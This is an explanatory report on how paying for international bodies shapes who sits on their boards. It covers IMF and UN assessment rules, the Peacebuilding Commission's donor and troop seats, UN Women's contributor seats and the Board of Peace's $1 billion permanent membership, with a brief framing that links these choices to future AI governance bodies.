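# Seats for the largest contributors: how paying for an international body shapes who governs it, and what this means for developing countries and AI governance

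## How international bodies choose their boards and pay their bills

Contribution-based seating is any rule that gives a state a board seat, a longer term or more votes in an international body because of what that state pays or provides. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, and the World Bank, which lends for development, both give more votes to members that put in more money, but most UN bodies do not. In the UN General Assembly, the United States and Tuvalu have one vote each, though the United States must pay 22,000 times as much towards the regular budget. The choice between these arrangements matters most to poorer countries, which can seldom pay enough to win a seat. Governments will face the same choice for any body they set up to oversee the most capable AI systems.

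### The assembly and the board

International bodies usually have an assembly of all member states, which meets rarely, and a smaller governing board (sometimes called a council or committee), which takes decisions between those meetings. Under the board, a chief executive runs the staff. *Executive Boards in International Organizations* (Martinez-Diaz, 2008) treats this structure as a way for many governments to supervise one staff from a distance while disagreeing among themselves. An assembly of 190 states cannot do that week by week. The paper cites experts on company boards who advise having no more than ten or twelve directors, because in larger groups the discussion gets worse and people leave the work to each other. The World Trade Organization kept its councils open to every member, and critics count that among the main reasons it struggles to make decisions.

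A board small enough to work has no room for most members. Martinez-Diaz compared the design of twelve boards, as they stood in 2006 and 2007, to see how well it equipped them for four jobs. A board can act as a political counterweight, checking the staff's decisions against the national interests of the governments its directors represent. It can also monitor the chief executive's performance, give every member a hearing, and think about strategy. These jobs conflict. Close political control needs directors who take instructions from their governments and meet constantly, whereas strategy needs a few experienced people who are somewhat removed from daily business. He sorted the boards into three models.

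| Model | Bodies | Directors | Meetings | Control by governments | Hearing for all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate-and-control | IMF, World Bank, four regional development banks | 12–24 | From three a week to one or two a month | Strong | Medium |
| Direct representation | OECD, European Investment Bank, Bank for International Settlements | 21–31 | 6–12 a year | Medium | Strong |
| Constituency-based oversight | World Health Organization, UN Development Programme, Global Environment Facility | 32–36 | 2–3 a year | Weak | Strong |

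Martinez-Diaz thinks delegate-and-control makes sense for lenders, because the states that supply most of the money will only do so if they keep some control over its use. This leaves the other members with less influence. At the IMF, directors representing 18 per cent of the membership could form a simple majority. In his table he rates boards of this type "medium" as forums, but in his text he calls them relatively ineffective, and the second judgement fits his figures better.

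He notes that he measured how the boards were designed, not how they behaved. The European Investment Bank, which belongs to the EU's member states, shows why that distinction matters. Every member has a place on its part-time board, which should reduce the influence of the large shareholders. But a management committee of nine runs the bank daily, and four of the nine always come from the four largest shareholders. Large contributors that lose influence on a body's board may well regain it through its management.

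### Membership, seat, vote and veto

Membership, seats, votes and vetoes are easy to confuse. A member attends the organisation's assembly and takes on its obligations, which usually include dues. A seat is a place on the governing board. Some states have their own seat, and others share one as part of a constituency, a group of states with a single representative. In 2007 the largest constituency at the IMF had 24 countries, and its director had to cast all their votes as a block. A vote is a share in a decision, and the shares may be equal or unequal. A veto is the power to stop a decision alone.

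The UN has 193 members, but its Security Council has only 15 seats. Each seat has one vote, and the five permanent members each have a veto. Other vetoes are less obvious. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a group of mostly rich countries. When Martinez-Diaz wrote about it, it had a special voting rule for difficult cases, which let three or more members block a decision if together they had contributed at least 25 per cent of the capital. The United States had contributed 24.98 per cent, so it needed only two allies, of any size, to block a decision.

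Most of the time, international bodies make decisions without a vote. Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news site, reports that the UN General Assembly settles most budget questions by consensus and needs a two-thirds majority on the rare occasions when it votes. Voting weights still matter when decisions are made by consensus, because members can work out who would win a vote. At the IMF, according to Martinez-Diaz, the chair takes the weighted votes into account when judging whether a consensus exists.

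### Grounds for giving a state a seat

The simplest basis for allocating seats and votes is the legal equality of states, which gives each state the same share. Every OECD member, for example, sits on the OECD's council. *Representation and Governance in International Organizations* (Rapkin, Strand and Trevathan, 2016) reports the usual complaint that powerful states make sure nothing important depends on equal votes.

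Many bodies with fewer board seats than member states divide the seats by region. For elections, UN members form five regional groups: Africa, Asia-Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe and Others (the others include Canada and Australia). The groups can get different numbers of seats. On the board of the UN Development Programme, the Western group had 12 of the 36 seats in Martinez-Diaz's data, and Africa had eight.

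Giving each regional group the same number of seats can also be unfair. Edwards (2026), in *Regional Groupings and the Distribution of Political Power in International Organizations*, counts 51 Asia-Pacific states and 26 Western ones that compete for elected seats on the Security Council, where each group has two seats with two-year terms. If each group took strict turns, a Western state would serve once in 26 years and an Asia-Pacific state once in 51. The African group rotates fairly strictly, but the Western group often has contested elections, in which a candidate's power and contributions count for more. Paying can therefore help a state win a seat that is formally allocated by region.

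A regional system can also keep a state off the board entirely. Kazakhstan produces more uranium than any other country and joined the International Atomic Energy Agency over thirty years ago. But until November 2025 it belonged to none of the agency's eight regional groups, so it could not stand for the board. Edwards counts 17 states that have been in this position.

Some international bodies give members a larger say because they pay more. The UN Peacebuilding Commission, which advises on countries coming out of war, reserves some of its seats for top contributors, and votes at the IMF follow each member's quota, the sum it subscribes. Other bodies give a larger say to members that are important in their field. The International Labour Organization (ILO), for instance, keeps seats for the states of chief industrial importance. Rapkin and colleagues use the term "capacity representation"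 for giving a larger say to the members best able to carry out the organisation's task. The two grounds are hard to separate in practice, because money is one kind of capacity, alongside peacekeeping troops and technical skill, and rich states tend to have plenty of each.

Finally, a state may get a seat because the decisions will affect it. The council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, has seats for countries that export the same minerals from mines on land and would lose income if seabed mining lowered prices. Importers, investors and developing countries have their own groups of seats. Hardly any international body takes population into account, though it is the obvious ground to anyone used to national elections. Rapkin and colleagues conclude that no mixture of grounds is technically best and that every real system is a political compromise.

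Governments were already making such compromises a century ago. The founders of the ILO in 1919 gave eight of the twelve government seats on its first governing body to the leading industrial states. At the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which created the IMF and the World Bank, governments tied votes to financial contributions, and the IMF's five largest vote-holders (the United States, Britain, France, India and China) each appointed a director of their own. Under Article 23 of the UN Charter, signed in 1945, the General Assembly must consider two criteria when it elects members of the Security Council: first a state's contribution to peace and security and to the UN's other purposes, and also equitable geographical distribution. The contribution need not be financial. Geography became more important in 1963, when the Assembly voted to enlarge the council and set the number of elected seats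 for each region.

### How states pay

An assessed contribution is a payment that member states must make, on an agreed scale. The UN bases its scale on capacity to pay, and the General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets out the method for 2025 to 2027. The calculation starts with each state's national income, averaged over periods of three and six years, and makes an allowance for debt. If a state's income per head is below average, the UN then reduces the income on which it pays by 80 per cent of the percentage shortfall. A country with half the average income per head therefore gets a 40 per cent reduction. Richer members pay the difference. No state pays less than 0.001 per cent of the budget or more than 22 per cent, and none of the least developed countries (the UN's official list of the poorest and most vulnerable states) pays more than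 0.01 per cent.

The United States pays the maximum 22 per cent and China 20.004 per cent, far more than Japan's 6.93 per cent. Bhutan, Tuvalu and more than two dozen others pay the minimum. Paying more does not give a state more votes, but under Article 19 of the Charter, a state loses its vote in the Assembly if its arrears reach two full years of dues. The Assembly may still let the state vote if it fell behind for reasons beyond its control, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* web page.

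Voluntary core contributions are payments that a state chooses to make and that the body may spend as its board decides. An earmarked contribution is also voluntary, but the donor restricts it to a purpose, place or project, which may be broad or narrow. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Data Standards for United Nations System-Wide Reporting of Financial Data* (2023) classifies as earmarked both grants for a single named project and contributions to a pooled fund, where a UN-led committee allocates the combined money of several donors.

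Most funding for the UN's development and humanitarian work is now earmarked. The United Nations' *Key Messages from the 2025 Report on Funding* (2025) reports that this work received $45.6 billion in 2023, of which 18.8 per cent was core money of any kind. Of the voluntary money alone, 12.7 per cent was core. The board of a typical UN development agency can therefore freely allocate only a small part of the budget, which limits the value of any board seat.

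Development banks, by contrast, raise money by selling shares to their members. Members pay part of the price in cash, called paid-in capital, and promise to pay the rest if the bank cannot meet its debts. The bank keeps the cash, borrows against its capital and lends the proceeds. Buying shares also gives members votes, much as it does in a company.

### Which countries count as developing

The UN has no single definition of a developing country. Its financial statistics use the category "programming countries", meaning those covered by a resident coordinator, the UN's senior development official in a country. In January 2023, this category included 162 countries and territories. The least developed countries are a much smaller group. In negotiations, many governments go by membership of the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries.

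The OECD's Development Assistance Committee, which the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office (2025) describes as the 32 major contributors of official aid, keeps a list of countries eligible to receive aid. The list covers all the least developed countries, as well as other low- and middle-income countries apart from a few, such as EU members. A country leaves the list after three consecutive years above the World Bank's high-income threshold.

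The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) explains how the bank sorts 218 economies each year into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income, according to national income per head. People often use "developing" for everything below the top group. For the year to June 2026, the bank set the high-income line at $13,935. An economy can change groups for reasons other than growth. Togo moved up in 2026 mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7 per cent, which raised its calculated income per head.

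China counts as developing on all three approaches. It has a UN resident coordinator, negotiates alongside the Group of 77, and is still an upper-middle-income country in the July 2026 figures that UDLAP Observatorio Global's *Mapped* reproduces, which also keeps it on the OECD list. It is not one of the least developed countries. China is also the second-largest payer to the UN budget, and it gives aid but does not belong to the donor committee. A board that divides its seats between donors and developing countries has to decide which group China belongs to, and that decision can change the balance between them.

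### Legitimacy

A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to govern, and in the sociological sense if the people or states it governs believe it has that right. Judging the first takes argument, while judging the second takes evidence about what those people or states think and do. A body can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. For example, a body with indefensible rules may be widely trusted because few people know how it works.

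On either meaning, people appeal to fair procedure (who had a say, and whether the rules applied evenly) or to good results. Rapkin and colleagues make a claim about belief and procedure. They argue that members who think representation is unfair will also see the resulting decisions as biased and feel less bound to comply. This is plausible, but they support it only with reasoning and do not test it.

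The IMF's record only partly supports them. Martinez-Diaz, writing in early 2008, traced the fund's "twin crises of relevance and legitimacy" partly to a board that gave the large shareholders control to the detriment of the other members. He granted that this control had also kept those shareholders' support. During the financial crisis that followed, governments put new money into the IMF before the changes to voting shares that they had agreed in 2008 took effect. The need for a lender seems to have outweighed doubts about who sat on the IMF's board, at least for a while.

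## Seats reserved for the top donors in two UN bodies

The UN Peacebuilding Commission and UN Women, the UN's agency for women's rights, both reserve board seats for their largest donors. Neither sets a price for these seats, unlike Donald Trump's Board of Peace, where a fixed sum buys permanent membership. A state must pay more than most others, and the other large donors must then agree that it can have the seat.

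### How the Peacebuilding Commission fills its 31 seats

Governments created the UN Peacebuilding Commission in 2005 as an advisory body to bring together everyone involved in a country's recovery from war, including its own government, its neighbours, donors, lenders and the states that had sent peacekeepers. The five permanent members of the Security Council wanted it to be a subsidiary of the Council, while many other governments wanted it to answer to the General Assembly. As a compromise, both bodies adopted the same text on 20 December 2005, the General Assembly as resolution 60/180, *The Peacebuilding Commission* (2005), and the Security Council as *Resolution 1645* (2005).

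The commission's governing board, the Organizational Committee, has 31 members, who serve renewable terms of two years. The text sets out five steps for choosing them:

1. The Security Council selects seven of its own members, including permanent members.
2. The Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), the UN's main body for economic and social questions, elects seven of its members from the regional groups.
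3. The ten largest financial contributors to the UN choose five from among themselves.
4. The ten largest providers of troops and police to UN missions choose five from among themselves.
5. The General Assembly elects seven more, taking into account regional balance and experience of recovering from conflict.

The order matters because a state can hold a seat in only one category at a time. The donors pass over any state already seated in the first two steps, and the troop providers pass over any state seated in the first three. Without this rule, the United States could hold one seat as a permanent member of the Security Council and another as the largest donor. The rule also lets states further down each list onto the board.

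The text did not make clear whether all five permanent members would sit on the committee. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1646* (2005) settled this the same day by giving all five a seat and adding two elected Council members, chosen each year. The meeting record (UN Security Council, 2005) shows 13 votes in favour, with Argentina and Brazil abstaining. According to Security Council Report's *Peacebuilding Commission* (2006), a briefing from an independent group that follows the Council, some governments saw this arrangement as a way to bring the Council veto into the commission's work. But the commission decides everything by consensus, so any of its 31 members can block a decision, and the five gained permanent seats rather than a special veto.

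### Which payments count

The UN ranks donors by their average yearly contributions to the UN system, assessed and voluntary combined, over the last three calendar years for which it has figures. The founding text does not distinguish core money from earmarked money, so a grant for food aid in a single country counts as much as a core contribution of the same size.

The UN circulated its first ranking of donors in January 2006, and the president of the General Assembly asked for a fuller one. Global Policy Forum's *Top Ten Providers of Assessed Contributions to UN Budgets* reproduces the UN's notes to the new list, which describe 28 sets of figures from 22 UN entities. The ten largest donors had paid more than $33 billion over three years. The notes list the European Community's payments separately, at $822 million for 2004 alone. That money did not count towards any member state's total,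 and the Community could not take a donor seat. Its successor, the European Union, may attend all the commission's meetings but is not a member.

The list from the United Nations (2022) covers about forty organisations, among them the World Food Programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Trade Organization. Because the ranking averages contributions over three years, a cut or increase in spending takes time to change a state's rank. Britain paid $3.9 billion in 2019 and only $2.2 billion in 2021, when four other states paid more, but it still ranked third over the three years.

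Payments to the UN Peacebuilding Fund also count, but they are too small to affect the ranking much. The fund's *Donor Commitments and Pledge Tracker* (2025) lists Germany as its largest donor. Germany committed $52 million in 2021, less than 1 per cent of what it paid to the UN system that year. Sweden cut its yearly commitment to the fund by four-fifths between 2020 and 2025 and still has a donor seat in 2026. Japan also has one, though it is not among the fund's five largest donors. The donor seats on the Peacebuilding Commission therefore depend mainly on general spending on the UN, and a state can hold one while giving very little to peacebuilding.

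### Six candidates for five seats

The table compares the 2022 ranking with the seats listed in the United Nations' *PBC Members for 2026*. The years do not quite match, because the UN Secretary-General sent the Assembly a newer ranking, compiled on the same basis, for the term that covers 2026 (Guterres, 2024).

| Donor | Average yearly payments, 2019–2021 | How it has a seat in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
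| United States | $11.8 billion | Security Council (no longer takes part) |
| Germany | $5.6 billion | Donor seat |
| Britain | $3.1 billion | Security Council |
| Japan | $2.5 billion | Donor seat |
| Sweden | $2.2 billion | Donor seat |
| China | $1.9 billion | Security Council |
| Canada | $1.5 billion | Donor seat |
| Norway | $1.4 billion | Donor seat |
| Netherlands | $1.2 billion | ECOSOC |
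| France | $1.2 billion | Security Council |

All ten have a seat. Four hold theirs as permanent members of the Security Council, which leaves six states for the five donor seats. In 2026 the sixth, the Netherlands, sits on the board through ECOSOC.

The top donors and the states holding their seats have changed little. The same ten states were on the list for 2015 to 2017 that Espinosa Garcés (2018), then president of the General Assembly, sent to member states. General Assembly records show Canada, Germany, Japan and Sweden in donor seats around the start of 2016 and again in late 2019 (UN General Assembly, *Decision 74/412*). All four also held seats in the 2021–2022 term and hold them in 2026. The fifth seat went to the Netherlands in 2016 and 2021–2022, and to Norway in 2019 and 2026.

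The tenth-largest donor paid an average of $1.06 billion a year in 2015–2017 and $1.2 billion in 2019–2021, when the eleventh paid about $235 million less. China is the only one of the ten that counts as a developing country on any of the usual definitions, and it has its seat through the Security Council, so in practice only rich countries compete for the donor seats.

Under the founding text, the ten are to give "due consideration" to the size of contributions, which leaves room for bargaining. Accounts of the first choice differ. Security Council Report understood that the top five donors without a seat would take the places. A leaked cable from the US Mission to the United Nations (2006) instead describes a rotation that US diplomats had arranged so that every top donor would take part at some point in the first two terms. Germany pressed for a longer-term rotation, with Japan's position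 in mind. The outcome fits the cable better, since Norway got a seat although Sweden and Canada had each paid slightly more in 2004. If the donors meant to share the seats evenly, the arrangement did not last, since Germany and Japan both had seats in 2006 and in each of the later terms mentioned above.

The United States could not take a donor seat because it already had a seat through the Security Council, but it belonged to the group of ten donors that made the choice and acted as the group's facilitator. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 8 May 2006* (2006) gave the names of the first five, and its *Letter dated 11 December 2020* (2020) again announced the donors' choice. Permanent members that rank among the top ten donors therefore have their own seats and also help choose who gets the donor seats.

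### How the General Assembly offset the donor seats in 2006

By May 2006, the first four steps had filled 24 seats. Nine had gone to the Western group, seven to Asia, five to Africa, two to Eastern Europe and one to Latin America and the Caribbean. Four of the nine Western seats were donor seats, and another four were Security Council seats, which went to Denmark and the three Western permanent members.

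The Latin American group had objected before the donors chose. ECOSOC had given each region one of its seven seats and the other two to Africa and Asia. That left Brazil as the only Latin American member, since no state from the region had a seat as a donor, as a troop provider or through the Security Council.

In resolution 60/261, of 8 May 2006, the Assembly used its own seven seats to compensate. It promised every regional group at least three seats on the whole committee. It gave three of its own seats to Latin America and the Caribbean, two to Africa, one each to Asia and Eastern Europe, and none to the West. The table combines this allocation with the member list in the UN General Assembly's *82nd plenary meeting* (2006).

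| Regional group | Security Council | ECOSOC | Donors | Troops and police | General Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Asia | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Western Europe and Others | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

This made a large difference for Latin America, whose seats rose from one in 24 to four in 31. It affected the Western group less, reducing its share from 37.5 to 29 per cent, still about twice its share of UN members (around 15 per cent). The Assembly could not lower that share further with the seats it had, because it could add members from other regions but could not remove Western ones. Without the commission's donor seats, and with everything else the same, the Western group would have had five of 26 seats, or 19 per cent.

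Dividing the Assembly's seats by region also had a drawback, because countries with experience of rebuilding after a war had to compete within their own group. The seats were meant partly for such countries, and they were the only ones open to every UN member not already on the commission. Croatia beat Bosnia and Herzegovina by 119 votes to 64 for the Eastern European seat, though both had been through the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Egypt and Burundi won the African seats with 158 and 139 votes, against 70 for Libya, and Fiji beat the Philippines. The Latin American group put forward only three candidates, Chile, El Salvador and Jamaica, and the Assembly elected them without a ballot. Burundi was also one of the first two countries whose recovery the commission considered.

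The Assembly's president told members that the division of seats would not set a precedent, but the pattern has continued. None of the seven states holding Assembly seats in late 2019 was Western, and none is in 2026. The full committee for 2026 has seven African members, seven from Asia and the Pacific, three from Eastern Europe, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and nine from the Western group, counting the United States. One ECOSOC seat is empty and there is one fewer Asian member than in 2006, but the regional balance is otherwise the same.

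### Developing countries' fears of donor influence

Developing countries had a majority, although the Western group held many seats for its size. In 2006, members of the Group of 77 held 17 of the 31 seats, not counting China. Some of them still worried that donors would have too much influence.

According to Security Council Report, their main concern was institutional donors such as the World Bank and the IMF, which are invited to every meeting under the founding text. Many donor governments wanted the commission to work mostly through informal meetings about particular countries, where those with money, troops and local knowledge could agree on what to do next. Some Group of 77 members preferred the practice of ECOSOC and the General Assembly, where governments negotiate a written text line by line. Negotiating a formal text gives a poor country a chance to object to a plan before it is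 agreed, whereas an informal discussion is likely to give more influence to the participant who can pay for the plan, whatever the seating rules.

The commission's first rules of procedure partly addressed this concern. The institutions would take full part in meetings about particular countries, but only states could block a consensus. Members put off the harder question of what kind of document a meeting should produce.

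Security Council Report published its account on the day the committee first met, so it shows only what governments expected. It suggests that the five donor seats were a fairly small part of the dispute. Developing countries were at least as angry about the permanent members' fixed places, and relations were already poor because of disagreements over the UN budget and management reform.

### Seats for sending troops

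The troop and police seats follow the same procedure as the donor seats. For each year, the UN calculates the monthly average number of personnel a state has in its missions. It then averages the three yearly figures. The ten largest providers choose five states from among themselves that do not already have a seat.

| Category | 2006 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway | Canada, Germany, Japan, Norway, Sweden |
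| Troops and police | Bangladesh, Ghana, India, Nigeria, Pakistan | Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan, Rwanda |

In both years, rich countries held every donor seat and developing countries held every troop seat. When the current term began in January 2025, Bangladesh, Nepal and Rwanda were on the UN's list of least developed countries. None of them could pay close to the billion dollars a year needed to get on the donor list. The troop seats let them qualify by contributing soldiers and police, and Rwanda, with about 14 million people, has as strong a claim as India.

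Contributions of soldiers are hard to compare with contributions of money. The UN pays governments for the troops they send, so these governments get back at least part of what they spend, though the UN has often paid late because member states owed it dues. But soldiers on UN missions can die, and a list based only on money would ignore that risk.

The troop list also seems easier to enter than the donor list. Ethiopia came first in 2015–2017, with an average of 8,202 personnel. By the end of 2024 it had 1,530 and had dropped to eleventh, according to UN Peacekeeping's *Uniformed Personnel Contributing Countries by Ranking* (2024), while Indonesia, Morocco and Tanzania had joined the top ten. That ranking covers a single day, whereas the commission uses three-year averages, which probably helps explain why Pakistan, ranked seventh, has a seat and Indonesia, ranked fifth, does not. Bargaining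 among the providers may also have played a part.

Troop seats do little for small states. China, which ranked tenth in 2015–2017, had an average of 2,747 personnel in UN missions, more than many countries could spare. The seats also favour some regions. Asian states held three of the five in 2006 and hold four in 2026, while Latin America had none in either year. Troop seats have given several poorer countries a reliable place on the board, but they have not made it representative of poorer countries in general.

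### UN Women's six contributor seats

The General Assembly created UN Women in July 2010 by merging four smaller UN offices. The founding resolution, 64/289, gave it a board of 41 states. Thirty-five hold regional seats: ten each for Africa and for Asia and the Pacific, six for Latin America and the Caribbean, five for the Western group and four for Eastern Europe. The other six seats are for contributing countries. Four go to states among the ten largest voluntary contributors to UN Women's core budget, and two to contributors outside the OECD's Development Assistance Committee. ECOSOC elects all 41 for three-year terms.

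Unlike the Peacebuilding Commission, UN Women counts only core contributions to its own budget when it allocates donor seats. A state's UN dues, its funding for other agencies and the money it earmarks for projects at UN Women do not count. This rewards states for giving core money, which UN agencies find hardest to raise, and gives those states a say over the core budget they fund.

Top-donor seats at UN Women are also cheaper, because its core budget is tiny beside the income of the whole UN system. UN Women's *UN-Women Executive Board Members* lists Finland, Germany, Norway and Switzerland as the four top donors on the board for 2026. Finland and Switzerland were not in the top ten of either Peacebuilding Commission list discussed above. A middle-sized donor with a particular interest in women's rights can gain a seat by concentrating its money on one agency.

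The four seats still shift the regional balance in the same direction as in the Peacebuilding Commission. The Western group holds five of the 35 regional seats, or 14 per cent, which is very close to its share of UN members. The four top donors, all of them Western, bring it to nine of the 41 seats, or 22 per cent. UN Women has no pool of extra seats to compensate the other regions, but its fixed regional quotas limit the imbalance. Even if Western states took all six contributor seats, they would have little more than a quarter of the board.

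The two seats for contributors outside the donor committee give developing countries a way to qualify. These countries would rarely make the top ten if ranked against Norway or Germany, but in a separate ranking they only have to give a large amount compared with others outside the committee.

Saudi Arabia used this category at the first election, in November 2010. It and Mexico were the only candidates for the two seats, and both were elected. At the time, Saudi women could not drive and needed a male guardian's permission to travel abroad. Human rights groups objected to Saudi Arabia's candidacy, but governments had no other candidates to choose from in the category.

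Iran, which the same groups opposed, ran for a regional seat and lost. It had seemed certain to win because the Asian group first put forward ten candidates for its ten seats. Timor-Leste then entered the race late and won the last seat, with 36 ECOSOC votes to Iran's 19.

Saudi Arabia's status as a contributor helped it avoid the test that Iran faced, because it put Saudi Arabia in a category with only one other candidate. But Timor-Leste's decision to stand against Iran mattered more. Without it, Iran would have got onto the board as easily as Saudi Arabia. A regional group that agrees on its candidates in advance protects them just as well as a donor category does. Donor seats are still more prone to uncontested elections because so few states are eligible. A regional group can usually find another candidate if governments want one, whereas a new candidate for a donor seat must first have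 given enough money.

Senegal later joined the board through the same category, though it is one of the least developed countries and could not have competed with the large Western donors. The category that admitted Saudi Arabia, a wealthy oil exporter with a poor record on women's rights, has therefore also admitted a poor country that chose to contribute. In 2026 both states hold regional seats instead. Saudi Arabia has an Asia-Pacific seat until the end of 2027, and Senegal has an African seat until the end of 2028. In March 2026 both seats for contributors outside the donor committee were empty. UN Women gives no reason, but states may prefer regional seats when they can get them, because those seats require no payment.

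### The two boards after the United States left

The United States withdrew from both bodies in January 2026. The Peacebuilding Commission's membership list still includes it, with a note that it stopped taking part on 7 January. Resolution 1646 reserves that seat for the United States as a permanent member of the Security Council, so no other state can take it unless the Council changes the rule. One ECOSOC seat is also vacant, which leaves the Commission with 29 active members out of 31. The withdrawal did not affect the five donor seats, because the United States never held one.

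The terms of all five donor seats end on 31 December 2026, and the absence of the United States could complicate the choice of the next donors. The founding text has the ten largest contributors to the UN system choose them, and does not require those contributors to take part in the commission. On a plain reading, the United States can still help choose the donors for a commission it has left. To drop out of the top ten for 2019–2021, it would have had to pay about 90 per cent less than it did. Because the ranking uses a three-year average, even a cut of that size would take time to remove it.

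The United States is not on the UN Women board for 2026, and all four top-donor seats are filled. One of the five Western regional seats was still vacant in March, pending an election, though UN Women does not link that vacancy to the American withdrawal. No state has a permanent seat on the board, so ECOSOC can elect a replacement whenever a member leaves.

The latest review of the UN's peacebuilding work, in 2025, did not change the Peacebuilding Commission's composition. The commission's consultations for the review were open to all UN members, according to its *Chair's letter on the 2025 Review of the Peacebuilding Architecture*, but the 2026 membership list has the same five categories as in 2005, with the same number of seats in each. The founding text requires the General Assembly and the Security Council to agree on any change resulting from a review. Each permanent member of the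 Security Council can therefore veto a proposal to abolish the donor seats, including the United States, even though it no longer attends the commission's meetings.

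## Permanent membership at a fixed price: the Board of Peace

Donald Trump launched the Board of Peace in January 2026 and chairs it. It grew out of his plan to end the war in Gaza. The UN Security Council had endorsed the board two months earlier as a temporary administration, but only for Gaza and only until the end of 2027, according to NDTV's *All About Trump's 'Board Of Peace' That Brokered Hamas Disarmament Deal*. The board's charter, however, does not mention Gaza and covers any area "affected or threatened by conflict". Under the charter, permanent membership costs more than $1 billion in cash.

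### What the charter offers

*Full text* (Magid) reproduces the charter sent with Trump's invitations. Only states that the chairman invites can join, and the charter has no criteria for choosing them. Members serve for up to three years, after which the chairman decides whether to renew their membership. The three-year limit does not apply to states that contribute more than $1 billion "in cash funds" within a year of the charter taking effect.

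The three years also run from the charter's entry into force, so a state that joins late gets a shorter term. The charter needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and 19 signed it on 22 January 2026, according to *Countries React to Invitations to Join the Board of Peace*, a briefing from the Polish research institute PISM. So the chance to buy permanent membership probably ends in late January 2027, and ordinary terms probably end in late January 2029.

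Only cash contributions count toward permanent membership of the Board of Peace. Sending troops does not, although it can earn a state a seat on the UN Peacebuilding Commission. By September 2026, Indonesia, Morocco, Kazakhstan, Kosovo and Albania had committed troops to the international force for Gaza, and Egypt and Jordan had agreed to train police (Freiberg, 2026, *Kosovo, Board of Peace officials sign agreement for country's participation*).

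Despite its name, the Board of Peace works like an assembly, since every member state belongs to it. Its governing board is a separate Executive Board. The chairman picks the Executive Board's members and can dismiss them, and paying does not secure a seat on it.

Each member state has one vote, and decisions need a majority of those present and voting. They also need the chairman's approval, so he could block a proposal that every other member supported. He approves the agenda, can veto the Executive Board's decisions and has the final say on what the charter means.

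The chairman can also remove a member, unless two-thirds of the members veto the decision. With 28 members, a veto takes 19 votes, so a removal stands if just ten members don't vote to veto it. One of those ten is the United States, which the chairman represents.

| | Member that has not paid | Member that pays more than $1 billion in time |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | By the chairman's invitation | By the chairman's invitation |
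| Votes | One | One |
| Term | Until about January 2029, then the chairman decides | No limit |
| Removal by the chairman | Possible unless two-thirds object | Possible unless two-thirds object |
| If the board dissolves | Membership ends | Membership ends |

Paying changes only how long a member's term lasts. In 2029 the chairman can drop a member that has not paid by not renewing its membership, and the other members have no say. If a member has paid, he has to decide to remove it, and the others could overturn that decision. This is little protection for $1 billion, and the charter makes no provision for refunds.

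Permanent membership also lasts only as long as the board does. The chairman can dissolve the board whenever he thinks it appropriate, and it lapses at the end of every odd-numbered year unless he renews it by 21 November. A state that paid in January 2027 could lose its permanent membership at the end of that year.

The three-year limit also applies to the United States. Trump's presidency ends on 20 January 2029, but he can remain chairman until he resigns or the Executive Board unanimously finds him incapacitated. Unless the United States pays in time, he could decide as a private citizen whether to renew its membership.

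### The White House and its critics

When news of the price came out in January, a White House account on X called the reports misleading and wrote, "There is no minimum membership fee to join the Board of Peace." Inquisitr's *Trump Demanding $1 Billion for Permanent Seat on His New 'Board of Peace?'* reproduces the post. A US official also told Bloomberg that joining is free and that $1 billion secures permanent membership, according to i24NEWS's *Trump administration proposes $1 billion fee for permanent Board of Peace membership*.

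The White House is right about admission. Just Security's *Expert Q&A on the Charter of the Board of Peace*, a legal analysis, also concludes that members do not appear to have to pay anything. But the White House then described permanent membership as an offer to partners who show "deep commitment" to peace, security and prosperity, and the only way to show that commitment under the charter is to pay.

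Critics have focused on who controls the money. Johnson and Hassan (2026) argue in *The Board of Peace and Funding for Gaza Reconstruction* that Trump has complete discretion over spending. He chairs the board in a personal capacity, and most of the nine Executive Board members work for him or have had close personal or business ties to him. Johnson and Hassan urge donors to withhold money until the board accepts major restructuring and independent oversight.

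Democrats on the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee made similar criticisms in October 2026. They said that Trump had not set up the financial monitoring that US funding for an international body normally requires, and that officials could not tell them whether US money might be used to pay Trump personally, according to JNS's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Dems chastise Trump, Kushner*. The senators are Trump's political opponents and published their report days before the midterm elections. But the board's own account supports their point about oversight. A source there said that the board would report on its finances to its own Executive Board when it judged the time right, according to O Dia's *Conselho da Paz patrocinado por Trump não recebeu um único dólar* (2026).

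The usual argument for giving contributors a larger say is that they should have some control over how a body spends their money. In a development bank, for example, states that buy shares get votes on the bank's decisions. The argument is weaker for the Board of Peace, because a state that pays it $1 billion gets no more say over spending than a member that pays nothing.

### Who joined and who stayed out

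The Board of Peace listed 28 members on its website in September 2026. The same 28 had joined by its first meeting in February, according to the list in Axios' *Trump's Board of Peace debuts* (2026).

Nineteen of them were developing countries by the World Bank's income groups for the year to June 2026, meaning that they fell below the high-income line:

- **High income (9):** Bahrain, Bulgaria, Hungary, Israel, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.
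- **Upper-middle income (12):** Albania, Argentina, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, El Salvador, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kosovo, Mongolia, Paraguay and Turkey.
- **Lower-middle income (7):** Cambodia, Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Pakistan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam.

No low-income country and no country in sub-Saharan Africa belongs to the board. Cambodia is the only member on the UN's list of least developed countries. The 19 developing members have just enough votes to overturn a removal if they all vote together.

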